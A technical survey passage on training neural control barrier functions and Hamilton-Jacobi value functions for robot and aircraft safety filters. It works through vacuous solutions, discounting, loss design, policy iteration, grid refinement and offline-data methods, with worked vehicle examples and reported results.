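The residual detects the empty set that the network trained on the barrier condition alone produced in the comparison. That network's average residual was 2.0, about 90 times that of the proposed method. Training on the squared residual alone certified 57% of the failure-free region, with an average violation of 0.016. Adding the extra term with λ = 0.2 reduced both figures slightly, to 55% and 0.015. A sampling method suited to cluttered spaces then raised the certified share to 62% and lowered the average violation to 0.011, the figures reported earlier.

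The contrast was similar for an aircraft model with seven state variables. Training with the barrier condition alone certified 0.00084% of the failure-free region, while training with the squared residual alone certified 71%. But the average violation was also higher with the residual, at 0.088 compared with 0.00027. These averages cover the whole failure-free region, including uncertified states, so they don't show how much of the 71% is actually safe.

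### A vacuous solution of the steady-state equation

Even an exact solution of the steady-state equation can certify nothing. Take a robot on a line that controls its velocity directly, so dx/dt = u with |u| ≤ 1, and let the margin be s = 1 − x². The robot can stand still, so every state between −1 and 1 is safe forever. The best control moves in the direction in which h rises, so the equation becomes

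min{ 1 − x² − h, |dh/dx| + γh } = 0.

The function h = 1 − x² is a solution, and it certifies every safe state. Its margin branch is zero everywhere, and its motion branch, 2|x| + γ(1 − x²), is positive on the whole interval.

The function h = −e^(−γx) is also a solution. Its slope is γe^(−γx), which cancels γh, so the motion branch is zero. The margin branch, 1 − x² + e^(−γx), is positive on the interval. The residual is therefore zero at every state, but h is negative everywhere, so the certified set is empty. The function −e^(−cv), which had zero validity loss for the vehicle, solves the vehicle's steady-state equation in the same way when c = γ.

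As in that example, h rises toward zero without reaching it. A real robot that kept moving in the direction of increasing h would leave the interval, but the steady-state equation applies to each state separately and doesn't account for the robot's path to the edge.

A constant function can cause the opposite error. With h = 0, the motion branch is zero for every system and the margin branch is at least zero throughout the failure-free region, so the residual is zero at all the training samples of Manda and colleagues. Yet the set where h ≥ 0 includes every failure-free state, even one in which a vehicle is about to hit the wall. The gradient of h is also zero, so the filter never changes a command. Standard definitions exclude this function by requiring a nonzero gradient on the boundary, but the loss does not enforce that condition.

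Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert (2025), in *Viscosity CBFs*, explain why the solution's uniqueness depends on whether the equation includes time. Value functions often have corners, where the gradient does not exist, so mathematicians use viscosity solutions, which test the equation at a corner with smooth functions that touch the value function from above or below. Hirsch and colleagues prove that the time-dependent equation, with its starting condition, has exactly one viscosity solution for a broad class of α and margins that are never negative. They find that a time-independent equation based on the barrier condition has many solutions, one for every non-negative barrier function. They expect that if the time-dependent solution converges as the horizon grows, its limit will certify the largest safe set, but they leave a precise proof to future work.

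### Choosing the right solution

Starting near the margin works in the example with the line. If the network starts at h = 1 − x² − d for a small positive d, with γ = 1, the residual is d at every state, and lowering the loss moves h up toward 1 − x². A network that starts at −e^(−x) has zero loss and stays there. Manda and colleagues' initialization therefore favours the useful solution, but the loss does not guarantee that training will reach it for a more complicated system.

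Discounting gives the equation a unique solution. Multiplying the margin t seconds ahead by e^(−λt), with λ > 0, makes the motion branch end in −λV instead of +γh. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) proves that a time-independent discounted equation has exactly one viscosity solution, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) gives a similar result for tasks that require reaching a goal. But Choi, Lee and colleagues point out in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) that for avoiding failure, the discounted value is zero throughout the largest certifiable set. If the robot on the line stands still, its discounted margin shrinks toward zero, so V = 0 from −1 to 1. V identifies the right set, but it has no slope inside the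 set for a filter to use.

The barrier condition requires giving later margins more weight. Choi and colleagues warn that, with this weighting, the value can be discontinuous or unbounded over an infinite horizon. For example, if a vehicle without brakes rolls past a line and keeps going, its margin becomes more and more negative while the weight on it grows, so the value falls without limit.

Their alternative starts from a set C that the user already wants to certify. The value function V describes the states that the system can reach only by passing through C, and the equation requires V to be at least h_C, a function that is positive inside C. On the line, with h_C = 0.25 − x², both −e^(−γx) and the zero function violate this requirement at x = 0. Choi and colleagues prove that the equation has a unique solution. They train a network on its inequalities and constrain the certified set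 to contain C and stay within the failure-free region. In a test on a system that moves like the vehicle, C was a disc of radius 4 inside a failure-free disc of radius 9. At the worst point on the learned boundary, h still fell at a rate of 0.0002 under the best control. The certified set cannot be empty, but the method does not guarantee that it is the largest one, and C must lie inside the largest certifiable set.

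Boundary values can play a similar role. Agrawal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Control Barrier Functions from Physics Informed Neural Networks*, adapt Zubov's equation, a tool for finding the states from which a system returns to rest. Their function W must equal 1 outside the safe set and be less than 1 inside it. An empty set fails this requirement, but imposing the requirement takes prior knowledge of where the safe set ends. Setting h = s along the edge of the failure-free region would be wrong for the vehicle, because when it touches the wall at 1 m/s, its margin is 0 but its value is −0.5.

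### Adding time to the network

Methods that keep time in the equation avoid the need to know the boundary. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe how DeepReach, an early neural method of this kind, does it. The network takes both x and τ as inputs. It first learns the starting condition, V(x, 0) = s(x), and training then extends the horizon gradually. A later version writes

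V(x, τ) = s(x) − τφ(x, τ),

where φ is the neural network, so the starting condition holds for any weights. The function −e^(−γx) no longer qualifies, because at τ = 0 and x = 0 it equals −1 instead of 1.

The average residual can be low even when the set defined by V is empty. Suppose V on the line starts at 1 − x², drops to −e^(−x) within the first thousandth of a second, and stays there. During the drop, the motion branch is very large, so the residual equals the margin branch. At x = 0 this branch rises from 0 to 2, with an average of about 1. The residual is zero from then on, so its average over a one-second horizon is about 0.001.

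Extending the horizon gradually makes such a drop easier to detect. If early training covers only the first hundredth of a second, the same drop gives an average residual of about 0.1. The formula for V also makes the drop less likely, because φ would have to reach about 2,000 at the end of it.

Training on the residual can also produce a set that is too large. In the comparison by Manda and colleagues, DeepReach was one of the two methods whose certified sets were too large. For the aircraft, it certified 95% of the failure-free region, with an average violation of 0.500. The equation has a unique solution, but training had not reached it.

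Park and Tu attribute much of the difficulty to where the samples lie. Their method simulates trajectories under the best control according to the current network, adds random noise, and trains on the states visited. It often matched the safety results of a more complicated method that also learns from a predictive controller, and its value functions were more accurate. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) also identifies data as a limit, because the boundary becomes harder to learn accurately as systems grow more complex.

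### Choosing the direction of the errors

No trained network makes the residual exactly zero everywhere. DeepReach penalizes positive and negative residuals equally, so its value can be too high as easily as too low. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, change the loss so that errors tend to make the network too cautious. Their systems may include an opponent, such as a pursuing aircraft, so the best control now has to work against the worst disturbance. Define

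r = ∂V/∂τ − max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d),

where d is the disturbance. This is the negative of the motion branch, so a positive r means that V is higher than the system can justify.

The network has the form V = s − τ · softplus(N), where N is the raw output, so V equals s at τ = 0 and is lower than s for τ > 0. The main loss term is the average of [r + ε]₊, with a small positive ε. This term penalizes r only above −ε, so an error smaller than ε still leaves r on the safe (negative) side of zero.

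On its own, this term allows a vacuous certificate. For the vehicle, the function V = p − 3τ gives r = −3 − v, which is at most −1 in the box, so the one-sided loss is zero. But after one second V is positive only if the vehicle is more than 3 metres from the wall, so it is positive nowhere in the two-metre box.

The tightness term prevents this by averaging

min( |r + ε|, s − V ).

The tightness term is zero only if, at every sample, either r equals −ε or V equals the margin. For V = p − 3τ with ε = 0.02, the term lies between 0.98 and 3 at τ = 1, depending on the speed. It restores the condition that distinguished b = 1 from weaker assumed brakes.

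A smaller third term, the average of [−(r + ε)]₊, penalizes values of r below −ε. Givens and colleagues added it to help optimization. It also penalizes the sudden drop described above, which barely affects the tightness term. A drop of 2 adds about 2 to this third term over a one-second horizon, however fast it happens. The exact solution is also penalized. For a vehicle moving away from the wall at 1 m/s, V = p and r = −1, so the term is 0.98 when ε = 0.02. This is a reason to give the term a low weight. Givens and colleagues use 0.15, compared with 1 for the one-sided term and 1.2 for the tightness term.

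### What the margin costs

If training found the exact solution of the shifted equation, call it V_ε, its error would have a simple bound. Givens and colleagues prove that

V(x, τ) − ετ ≤ V_ε(x, τ) ≤ V(x, τ),

where V is the true value function. The upper bound means that V_ε never labels an unsafe state safe. The lower bound follows because V − ετ has an r at least ε lower than V's and never exceeds the margin. It therefore satisfies both shifted inequalities, and V_ε is the largest function that does. Another way to see the bound is that V_ε subtracts εt from the margin t seconds ahead, which comes to at most ετ.

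The bound limits the error in the value, so how much of the safe region a given ε can exclude depends on how steeply the value rises away from the unsafe region. With s = p, ε = 0.02 and a one-second horizon, the vehicle loses a strip at most 2 centimetres wide, or about 1% of the box. If the margin were measured in units of 100 metres, so that s = p/100, the same ε would allow a strip up to 2 metres wide, which is the full length of the box.

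In exchange, the margin gives some protection against an inaccurate model. If r is at most −ε everywhere under the model, V remains a safe estimate as long as the model's error in the rate of change of V is at most ε. Givens and colleagues tested this with two aircraft by making the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the model assumed, each by a fraction M. The collision rate stayed about level until M reached roughly ε, then rose. The overlap with the true unsafe region fell roughly in proportion to ε.

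These guarantees assume exact solutions or conditions that hold everywhere, but a trained network still has some violations. Shifting the boundary after training can compensate for them, but this shrinks the set further.

### Removing the tightness term

The test problem has two aircraft that fly at constant speed and control only their turning. The evader must stay at least 0.25 units away from the pursuer for one second. Only three numbers are needed to describe their relative position and heading, so a grid computation can supply the correct answer. Givens and colleagues trained each version of their method five times and reported averages.

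The table gives misses as a share of unsafe states, false alarms as a share of safe states, and violations as the share of samples where V breaks an inequality. All versions except DeepReach use the network form that keeps V below s.

| Version | Misses | False alarms | Violations | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.0022 | 0.0059 | 0.253 | 0.046 |
| One-sided term only, ε = 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.348 |
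| One-sided and tightness terms, ε = 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0083 | 0.170 | 0.022 |
| One-sided and third terms, ε = 0.02 | 0.0006 | 0.0392 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Full method, ε = 0.02 | 0.0009 | 0.0071 | 0.012 | 0 |

With the one-sided term alone, the network classified every state as unsafe. It had no misses and no violations, so it would look perfect on those two columns alone. Adding the tightness term, with no other change, reduced the false-alarm rate from 100% to 0.83%.

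Givens and colleagues attribute the collapse to leaving out the tightness term, but the collapsed version also lacked the third term. With the third term and the margin in place, training without the tightness term did not collapse, though the result was more cautious. Only about 8.6% of all states are truly unsafe, so a false-alarm rate of 3.9% enlarged the unsafe region by about 42%. The full method enlarged it by about 8%.

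The full method's caution added few interventions in flight. In a test with 400 starting states for each of the five networks, the evader's nominal controller flew straight, and the filter took over whenever V was zero or negative. The grid solution had confirmed that the evader could escape from every starting state. When the pursuer always turned toward the evader, 17.8% of the runs without a filter ended in a collision, compared with 4.6% with DeepReach and none with the full method. DeepReach overrode the nominal controller in 5.4% of time steps and the full method in 5.5%. At equal miss rates, the full method's unsafe region was also smaller than DeepReach's.

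The full method also had an advantage on larger systems, where no grid solution was available and some starting states may have been impossible to save. With three vehicles and nine state variables, the collision rate was 15.5% without a filter, 12.6% with DeepReach and 4.2% with the full method. With a thirteen-variable drone, it was 8.5% without a filter, 8.1% with DeepReach and 5.2% with the full method. But the full method intervened with the drone in 1.4% of time steps, compared with 0.6% for DeepReach.

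### Why constant overriding can cause collisions

The collapsed network had a collision rate of 34.8%, almost twice the 17.8% without any filter. The two figures very probably come from the same starting states, because the ablation's rates for DeepReach and the full method match those in the pursuit test from confirmed safe starts, but not those in the other two-aircraft tests.

The likely explanation is how the filter chooses its commands, though this is an inference and not an experimental result. When V is zero or negative, the filter ignores the nominal controller and steers in the direction that raises V fastest. In the collapsed network V is never positive, so the filter is always in control. But the one-sided loss does not require the slope of V to point toward safety. If V falls fast enough with τ, r is below zero for a wide range of slopes, including wrong ones. The evader may then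 turn hard toward the pursuer when flying straight would have been safe.

In the vehicle example, this can happen with zero loss. Let V = p − (3 + 0.1v)τ. In the box, r is at most −0.8, so the one-sided loss is zero for ε = 0.02. At a one-second horizon, no state in the box has a positive value, and V rises as v falls, so the filter always commands full acceleration toward the wall. A vehicle at rest 1 metre from the wall, which would have stayed there without the filter, hits the wall after 1.4 seconds.

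## Enlarging a set that is already valid

The training losses described so far reward validity and size at the same time, so errors in one can offset errors in the other. Another approach starts with a valid certificate, however small its set, and then enlarges the set in steps meant to keep it valid. The starting certificate can come from a policy, a constrained optimization or a handwritten formula.

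### A policy's worst future margin

So and colleagues take any policy π, good or bad, and define V^π(x) as the lowest safety margin that the system will ever reach if it starts at x and follows π forever:

V^π(x) = min over t ≥ 0 of s(x(t)).

V^π is the value function from the previous section with a fixed policy π in place of the best control. Their first theorem is that V^π is a valid barrier function for every policy and every α. The minimum includes the present moment, so V^π is never above s and is negative at every failure state. As the system follows π, past moments drop out of the minimum, so V^π cannot decrease. π(x) therefore meets the barrier condition, which requires some allowed control that keeps V^π from decreasing too fast.

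The second theorem concerns a filter built on V^π. The states with V^π ≥ 0 are exactly the ones that π keeps safe. Because V^π is valid, the filter keeps the system inside this set under any nominal controller, even an unsafe one. It therefore protects at least every state that π protected.

For the vehicle and the wall, if π brakes at b m/s² when the vehicle is approaching and coasts otherwise, then V^π equals p − v²/(2b) for negative v and p otherwise. This is the barrier function with assumed braking b from the earlier examples. A policy that brakes at 0.25 m/s² certifies 67% of the box. A policy that always accelerates toward the wall eventually hits it from every state, so its V^π is negative everywhere and the certificate is vacuous, although the theorem still holds.

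Both theorems concern the exact function V^π. In practice, a network learns this function from simulated trajectories and can overestimate or underestimate it, and So and colleagues stress that they can claim no safety guarantee for the network unless someone verifies the barrier condition. The exact function can also have jumps, where the barrier condition is undefined. For example, under a policy that always coasts, a vehicle at rest 1 metre from the wall has a value of 1, but if it is moving toward the wall at any speed, the value is minus infinity.

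### The constant solution and the cost of discounting

V^π is trained with the rule from the first section, which any constant below every margin in the data satisfies. If the margins lie between −1 and 2, for example, a network can satisfy the rule by outputting −5 everywhere, which classifies every state as unsafe. *VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) points out that such constants also solve the undiscounted steady-state Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

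So and colleagues remove the constant by discounting. The rule replaces the prediction at the end of a simulated stretch of duration T with a weighted average of that prediction and the margins along the way. The prediction has weight e^(−λT), where λ is the discount rate, and the margins have the remaining weight. The other half of the rule mixes in earlier margins in a similar way. With λT = 0.1, the constant −5 no longer satisfies the rule, because averaging it with margins of at least −1 gives at least −4.62. More generally, applying the rule to two different candidate functions shrinks the largest gap between them by a factor of e^(−λT), so only one function can satisfy it.

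The discounted function no longer has to satisfy the barrier condition. Integration by parts turns its definition into

V_λ(x) = min over t ≥ 0 of [ s(x) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−λr) (ds/dr) dr ].

The function adds future changes in the margin to the current margin, giving less weight to changes further ahead. For a vehicle that approaches the wall under the coasting policy, its value is p − |v|/λ. With λ = 2, a vehicle 1.5 metres from the wall and approaching at 2 m/s has a value of 0.5 and counts as safe, although it needs 2 metres to stop.

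A smaller λ can make the discounted function more useful than the exact one. With λ = 0.5, it certifies approaching vehicles with p ≥ 2|v|. Braking can keep the vehicle within this boundary everywhere in the box, and the set covers 62.5% of the box, compared with the 50% that coasting protects. This result is not guaranteed in general, but it fits an observation by So and colleagues that discounting can help when the policy is far from optimal. They start training with a small λ and gradually lower it to zero. Once λ reaches zero, the loss no longer rules out the constant, so the method relies on the network already being close to the right function.

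Derajić and colleagues keep the undiscounted equation and rule out the constant solution by labeling a limited number of states. To label a state, they search for the sequence of commands that maximizes the lowest margin over the next K steps. The search tries only the corners of the control limits, such as full braking and full acceleration. Over 20 steps, the vehicle has about a million such sequences and a drone with 16 corners has about 10²⁴, so for larger systems the search keeps only the most promising ones. Discarding sequences can only lower a label, which makes it more cautious, but a short horizon can raise a label by missing a later collision.

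Derajić and colleagues tested the method on 15 systems and report large safe sets where training on the equation alone was conservative or failed. The method does not first ensure that the set is valid. It has no formal error bound, and they recommend checking every trained function in simulation.

### Repeating the step

Outside the certified set, the barrier condition requires V^π to rise, so the filter may act more safely there than π did. For this reason, So and colleagues treat the filtered controller as a new policy, learn its value function, build a new filter, and repeat. This resembles policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The second theorem guarantees that the set does not shrink from one round to the next, but they write only that "we can hope" for a larger set.

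The braking example shows why growth is not guaranteed. Here the starting policy brakes at 0.25 m/s², the nominal controller coasts, and α(h) = 10h. A vehicle 1 metre from the wall and closing at 1 m/s has V^π = −1, because gentle braking needs 2 metres. The filter first brakes fully, then eases off as V^π nears zero, because it changes the nominal command only as much as the condition requires. V^π approaches zero without reaching it, and the vehicle touches the wall at about two micrometres per second. The same happens from every state outside the set, so the exact certified set does not grow.

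This collision hardly matters in practice. The worst margin from that state has risen from −1 metre to less than a billionth of a metre below zero, a shortfall far smaller than a trained network's error would be. In a test by So and colleagues on a system that moves like the vehicle, two rounds produced a set that almost covered the largest certifiable one.

In the braking example, one round is enough to reach the largest certifiable set if the filter brakes fully wherever V^π is negative. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a rule of this kind. Inside the region that the current policy keeps safe, the new policy pursues the task using only controls that keep the system there, and outside that region it reduces risk as much as possible.

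For deterministic problems with finitely many states and controls, the region provably never shrinks, and the method converges to the largest valid region. Each round brings the risk function closer to the best possible one by at least a fixed factor, so in theory the starting policy affects only how long convergence takes. The proof does not carry over to neural networks. In experiments, the method had no violations on low-dimensional tasks and fewer than existing methods on high-dimensional ones.

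One of their risk functions is γ^N, where γ is a discount factor below 1 and N is the number of steps until the first violation. It is zero if no violation ever occurs, so discounting does not change the safe set. But like the discounted value in the previous section, it is flat inside the set. It can also be hard to learn near the edge, because with γ = 0.99, a violation 1,000 steps ahead gives a risk of only 0.00004.

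### Two quadcopters and a fighter jet

So and colleagues tested repeated improvement on two simulated quadcopters with twelve state variables in total. The quadcopters had to stay within communication range of each other and avoid an obstacle that could move faster than they could. The first policy flew them in circles and did not account for either requirement, so it was unsafe from many starting states. After two rounds of improvement, the share of unsafe starting states was close to zero, 90% lower than with the next best method. The researchers also flew two real drones around a four-legged robot, and the filter prevented collisions while keeping the drones within range.

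The F-16 model has sixteen variables and three controls. The jet had to stay within a range of altitudes, and the test used a nominal controller designed to dive toward the ground. In a two-dimensional slice of the state space, the learned filter kept the jet safe over a much larger region of starting states than the competing methods did.

The comparison may somewhat overstate the method's advantage. The standard neural baseline took its safe labels from a set around the nominal policy's resting state, and labels that cover a small region tend to produce small certified sets. The predictive controller had no known safe set in which to end its plans. But another baseline, the method of Liu and colleagues with its volume term, needs no safe labels.

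### Removing violations before adding volume

The two-phase algorithm of Strong and colleagues first drives all violations to zero and then enlarges the set. It needs no initial policy. It starts with an optimistic guess that gives the highest allowed value to every sampled state whose next state stays within the domain. The first phase can then shrink the resulting set until it is valid.

The second phase does not rule out an empty safe set, which Strong and colleagues acknowledge is possible. Their constraints require h to be at most −ε at states that leave the domain, for a small positive ε, and the constant h = −ε satisfies them all, as h = −1 did in the earlier example. The second phase minimizes the total amount by which h falls below zero, and this constant adds only ε per vertex to that total. With 441 vertices and ε = 0.001, the total is 0.441, and a useful certificate that is strongly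 negative at a few unsafe vertices can have a larger total. The optimistic start makes an empty safe set less likely, but the algorithm guarantees only a local minimum.

The number of iterations varied widely among the tests, all in two dimensions. For a linear system with a control input, the algorithm found a valid function in 10 iterations and enlarged its set for another 13. For a linear system without controls, it took 34 iterations to find a valid function and enlarged the set for another 9,966. A separate geometric method computed the exact largest set for both systems. The learned set for the second system, with extra samples placed along the boundary, also came close to the exact one. For a nonlinear system, the learned set was larger than the largest disc that a simple Lyapunov function could certify. This comparison is a weaker test because the largest safe set need not be a disc.

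### Correcting a hand-made barrier

Engineers can often write down a barrier function that is valid but too conservative. *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* (Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2022) keeps such a function and trains a network to add a correction to it. The loss favors a sum that is high at safe samples, low at unsafe ones, and consistent with the barrier condition. It can also penalize large corrections, which discourages the network from classifying every state as safe.

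Unsafe samples come from simulation. While the machine collects data under the partly trained filter, a model regularly predicts which states the machine will reach under that filter. If it predicts a violation, the program stores the predicted states as unsafe samples, and a slower planning controller takes over. This protects the machine during training, but the corrected function is not guaranteed to be valid, even though the original was.

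In the first test, a vehicle had a speed limit of 3 m/s and a hand-made barrier that enforced 2 m/s. The learned boundary was close to 3 m/s except near the start and end of the route, where the data contained no speeds near the limit. This test was easy because the acceleration had no limit and the loss penalized values below 3 − v at safe samples, where 3 − v is already the correct barrier. In the second, harder test, a ball had to roll to the middle of a tilting beam, and the hand-made barrier limited the tilt to 0.5 radians instead of 0.75. Dai and colleagues report that the learned filter respected the limits on tilt and turning speed for several choices of α, but they do not measure the certified set.

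### Refining a barrier on a grid

Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, enlarge a conservative barrier by calculation. They store its values on a grid and repeatedly replace h with

min{ s(x), h(x) + δ · max over u of ∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) },

where δ is a short time step. The standard grid method starts from the safety margin s, while this one starts from the existing barrier.

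If the starting set is valid, every later set is valid too, apart from errors due to the grid. The method adds a state only if some control can bring the system from there into the previous set without a failure on the way, and the system can then stay safe forever. An engineer can therefore stop the calculation at any time and still have a valid certificate. Stopping the standard method early can give an invalid one, because its early sets include states that lead to a collision later.

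In one example, a car must keep its distance from a slower car ahead. The hand-designed barrier ignores air resistance and friction, which help the car brake, so it is too cautious at high speed. Refinement recovered the largest certifiable set, so the car could hold its preferred speed longer before the filter slowed it down.

The starting set limits which states this method can add, because every added state must lead into it. For the vehicle and the wall, any starting set that includes all positions at rest is enough, because every vehicle that can stop in time will reach one of them. If a robot could be in either of two rooms with no door between them, and the starting set covers only one, refinement will never certify the other. An empty starting set, such as the one given by the constant h = −1, stays empty because no state can lead into it. Some training losses also fail to rule out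 this constant.

### Starting from an invalid barrier

A trained network often certifies some unsafe states, and refinement can then add more. Suppose the network wrongly certifies a vehicle that is 0.445 metres from the wall and closing at 1.7 m/s. A vehicle 1 metre away and closing at 2 m/s reaches that state after 0.3 seconds of full braking, so refinement may soon certify it as well, although the vehicle will crash from either state. The 2022 paper stated that no iteration makes the set less safe. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) withdraws this claim for arbitrary starting functions.

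Their remedy has two phases, like the algorithm of Strong and colleagues. The first phase only lowers h, which shrinks the set until it is valid. The second applies the original update, which can enlarge the set again. In one experiment, a real drone started with a small certified set around its hovering position. The set grew during flight, shrank when a simulated sensor registered wind from a fan, and grew again afterward. The drone crossed the windy passage in 9 of 10 trials, while a version without information about the wind failed in all 10.

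A faster variant, HJ-Patch, only lowers h and updates only grid points near the boundary of the set. It finds the largest valid set inside the starting one but cannot add anything outside it. This suits a network whose set is slightly too large. In a simulation of a wheeled robot that discovered obstacles as it drove, HJ-Patch, running without a graphics processor, prevented collisions in 9 of 10 runs. The full refinement was too slow to match this on the same hardware.

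Some engineers rely on a fixed backup manoeuvre instead of constructing a large invariant set. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also addresses this approach. A state counts as safe if the manoeuvre brings the system from there into a small set already known to be safe. The quality of the manoeuvre limits the certified set, just as the policy limits V^π. In a simulation by Tonkens and colleagues, a drone had to reach a goal behind an obstacle, and its backup manoeuvre was to stop and hover. The drone stayed safe but got stuck in front of the obstacle. With the refined function, it flew over the obstacle to the goal.

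Refinement can also start from such a manoeuvre. For an inverted pendulum, Tonkens and Herbert computed the value function of the backup policy on a grid and refined it until its set matched the largest certifiable set. The grid restricts the method to small systems. They typically consider models with at most six state variables, and at most four in the experiments that update the function during operation.

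## Set size lost to data limits and proof margins

Refinement on a grid needs the equations of motion and a system small enough to compute. When engineers lack either, they often deliberately certify a smaller set of states. They may exclude states that the training data do not cover, because the network's predictions there may be wrong. They may also add a margin to the barrier condition, so that checking it at sample points proves it for the states in between.

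### Training from a fixed dataset

A safety filter changes the machine's commands, so the machine may visit states that are not in the recorded data. Researchers can reduce this mismatch by collecting new data with each version of the filter and retraining. But a half-trained filter may cause accidents on a real machine, so some researchers train offline on a fixed dataset. The usual loss does not correct the network's output far from the data, and if the output there is too high, the filter treats an unsafe state as safe.

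Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, add a term that lowers h at unfamiliar states. Their data are recorded trajectories with every state labelled safe or unsafe, and the rest of the loss consists mainly of hinge penalties for the labels and the barrier condition. At each safe state, the training program draws random commands, predicts with a learned model where each would lead, and adds

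w · τ log Σ e^(h(x′)/τ)

to the loss. The sum runs over the predicted states x′, and w is a weight. This expression is a soft maximum, a smooth substitute for the highest h among the predicted states. If two of them have h = 0.5 and h = −1, and τ = 0.7, about 90% of the downward push goes to the first.

Many random commands lead back to states labeled safe in the data. At those states, the label penalty pushes h back up, with a weight of 1 against w = 0.5 in the simplest task. Far from the data, no term pushes h up, so h can keep falling whether or not the states are dangerous.

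An earlier method, in-distribution barrier functions, goes further and labels a state unsafe if only an unlikely command leads there. Tabbara and Sibai found that it needed careful tuning to keep the network from giving every state the same value, a degenerate solution. They also tried an extreme version that labels every state reached by a random command as unsafe. On a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, the average time above the limit rose from about 30 time steps without a filter to about 138 with a filter trained on these labels. Many of the states labelled unsafe lie next to recorded safe states, so the network receives contradictory labels.

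The softer penalty did better. The table averages over the nominal controllers tested both with and without a filter. For the navigation tasks, it gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, then the percentage with a collision. For the two robots with speed limits, it gives normalized reward, then cost.

| Task | No filter | Filter without the extra term | Filter with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
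| Navigation from position | 94.9 / 14.1 | 94.5 / 0 | 94.1 / 0 |
| Navigation from images | 95.0 / 29.0 | 73.0 / 11.0 | 90.0 / 0 |
| Swimmer | 0.32 / 1.49 | 0.26 / 2.34 | 0.30 / 0.59 |
| Hopper | 0.29 / 0.74 | 0.27 / 0.39 | 0.28 / 0.31 |

In the first task, the ordinary filter already prevented every collision, so the extra term could not reduce collisions further. With images, the more pessimistic filter was safer and also reached the goal more often, probably because the ordinary filter intervened wrongly on unfamiliar images. In the last two tasks, Tabbara and Sibai chose the best settings of the extra term for each trained model, which favours their method. None of these figures measures the certified set itself.

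### Learning from the best recorded commands

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, argue that such methods follow the data too closely and leave out much of the true safe set. Their method passes information about danger backward along recorded trajectories. For a state x and the recorded next state x′, the network's target is

(1 − γ)s(x) + γ min{ s(x), h(x′) },

where s is the safety margin and γ is slightly below 1. The discounting rules out constant solutions, as it does for So and colleagues. Because x′ comes from the data, training never relies on a guess about where an unrecorded command would lead.

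V-OCBF uses an expectile loss, which weights the squared error by τ when the network's output is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. This τ is unrelated to the one in the soft maximum. At τ = 0.99, an underestimate is weighted 99 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so training pushes the network's output toward the best recorded outcomes. An ordinary squared error would average over the recorded commands and so reproduce the safety of whoever issued them.

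Suppose the vehicle is 1 metre from the wall and closing at 1 m/s, and a whole braking manoeuvre counts as a single step. Braking at 0.25 m/s² gives a worst margin of −1, and full braking gives 0.5. If one recorded driver in ten brakes fully and the others brake at 0.25 m/s², the estimate is −0.85 at τ = 0.5, −0.25 at τ = 0.9 and 0.375 at τ = 0.99. The state is safe, but only τ = 0.99 certifies it. If no recorded driver brakes fully, the estimate is −1 at every τ. If a gust of wind, not the brakes, saved the one driver in ten, τ = 0.99 still gives 0.375 and certifies an unsafe state.

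The same trade-off appeared on simulated robots with speed limits. Each cell gives the total reward, then the cost.

| Robot | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 565 / 0 | 792 / 0 | 735 / 0.02 |
| Half Cheetah | 100 / 0 | 680 / 0 | 583 / 0.05 |
| Hopper | 97 / 0 | 770 / 0 | 527 / 0.27 |

Measured safety violations were zero at both τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.9, so the extra caution at 0.5 gave no measured safety benefit, and it reduced the Hopper's reward by seven eighths. At 0.99, violations occurred and the reward also fell. Tayal and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to lucky outcomes.

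They also compared methods on a car that drives at constant speed near a round obstacle. V-OCBF kept the car safe in 92.6% of runs from random starting states, Tabbara and Sibai's method in 90.9%, and a barrier function trained on demonstrations without either remedy in 81.9%. Both offline methods came close to the maximum of about 94.8%, which is below 100% because a car heading straight for the obstacle cannot turn away in time if it starts less than 0.53 units from the obstacle's centre.

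Tayal and colleagues obtained these percentages by simulating the controllers and counting safe runs, though they call them the volume of the safe set. A filter can keep the car safe from states that its certificate excludes, so the comparison does not show how large the certified sets are. The gap of 1.6 percentage points is also weak support for their claim that the earlier method substantially underestimates the safe region.

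Another of their tests supports caution about unfamiliar states. The share of safe runs fell from 98.3% to 94.6% when they trained the barrier function on a learned model of the car, which can be wrong about commands missing from the data.

### When the pessimism is justified

Suppose the recorded drivers never exceeded 0.5 m/s in either direction, and training treats all faster states as unsafe. The resulting certificate can be valid, because the vehicle can stay below that speed and still stop before the wall. But it covers only 25% of the box, while the largest certifiable set covers 83%. Engineers who know the equations of motion and the braking limit can calculate that the missing states are safe. The certificate excludes them only because no recorded driver went that fast.

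Excluding speeds above 0.5 m/s is reasonable if nobody knows how the brakes behave there. The brakes might fade, and the recordings don't show whether they do. Whether such an exclusion is reasonable depends on whether the data are the only source of knowledge about the excluded states, and on how bad a wrong guess would be. Engineers can test whether the learned boundary merely follows the data's coverage by adding safe recordings from new states. If the boundary moves outward although the machine and its surroundings are unchanged, the old boundary marked the edge of the data.

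### Proving a condition between sample points

Even with plenty of data, checking the barrier condition at sample points doesn't prove that it holds between them. Let q(x) be the slack at state x, the amount by which the condition holds there, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of q, so that q changes by at most L per unit of distance. If every state is within ε of a sample and the slack at every sample is at least Lε, then q cannot be negative anywhere. MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025) give a rule of this kind for the barrier condition in *CPED-NCBFs*, along with similar rules for the safe and unsafe labels. They point out that a steep function needs large margins, which make the safe set too restrictive.

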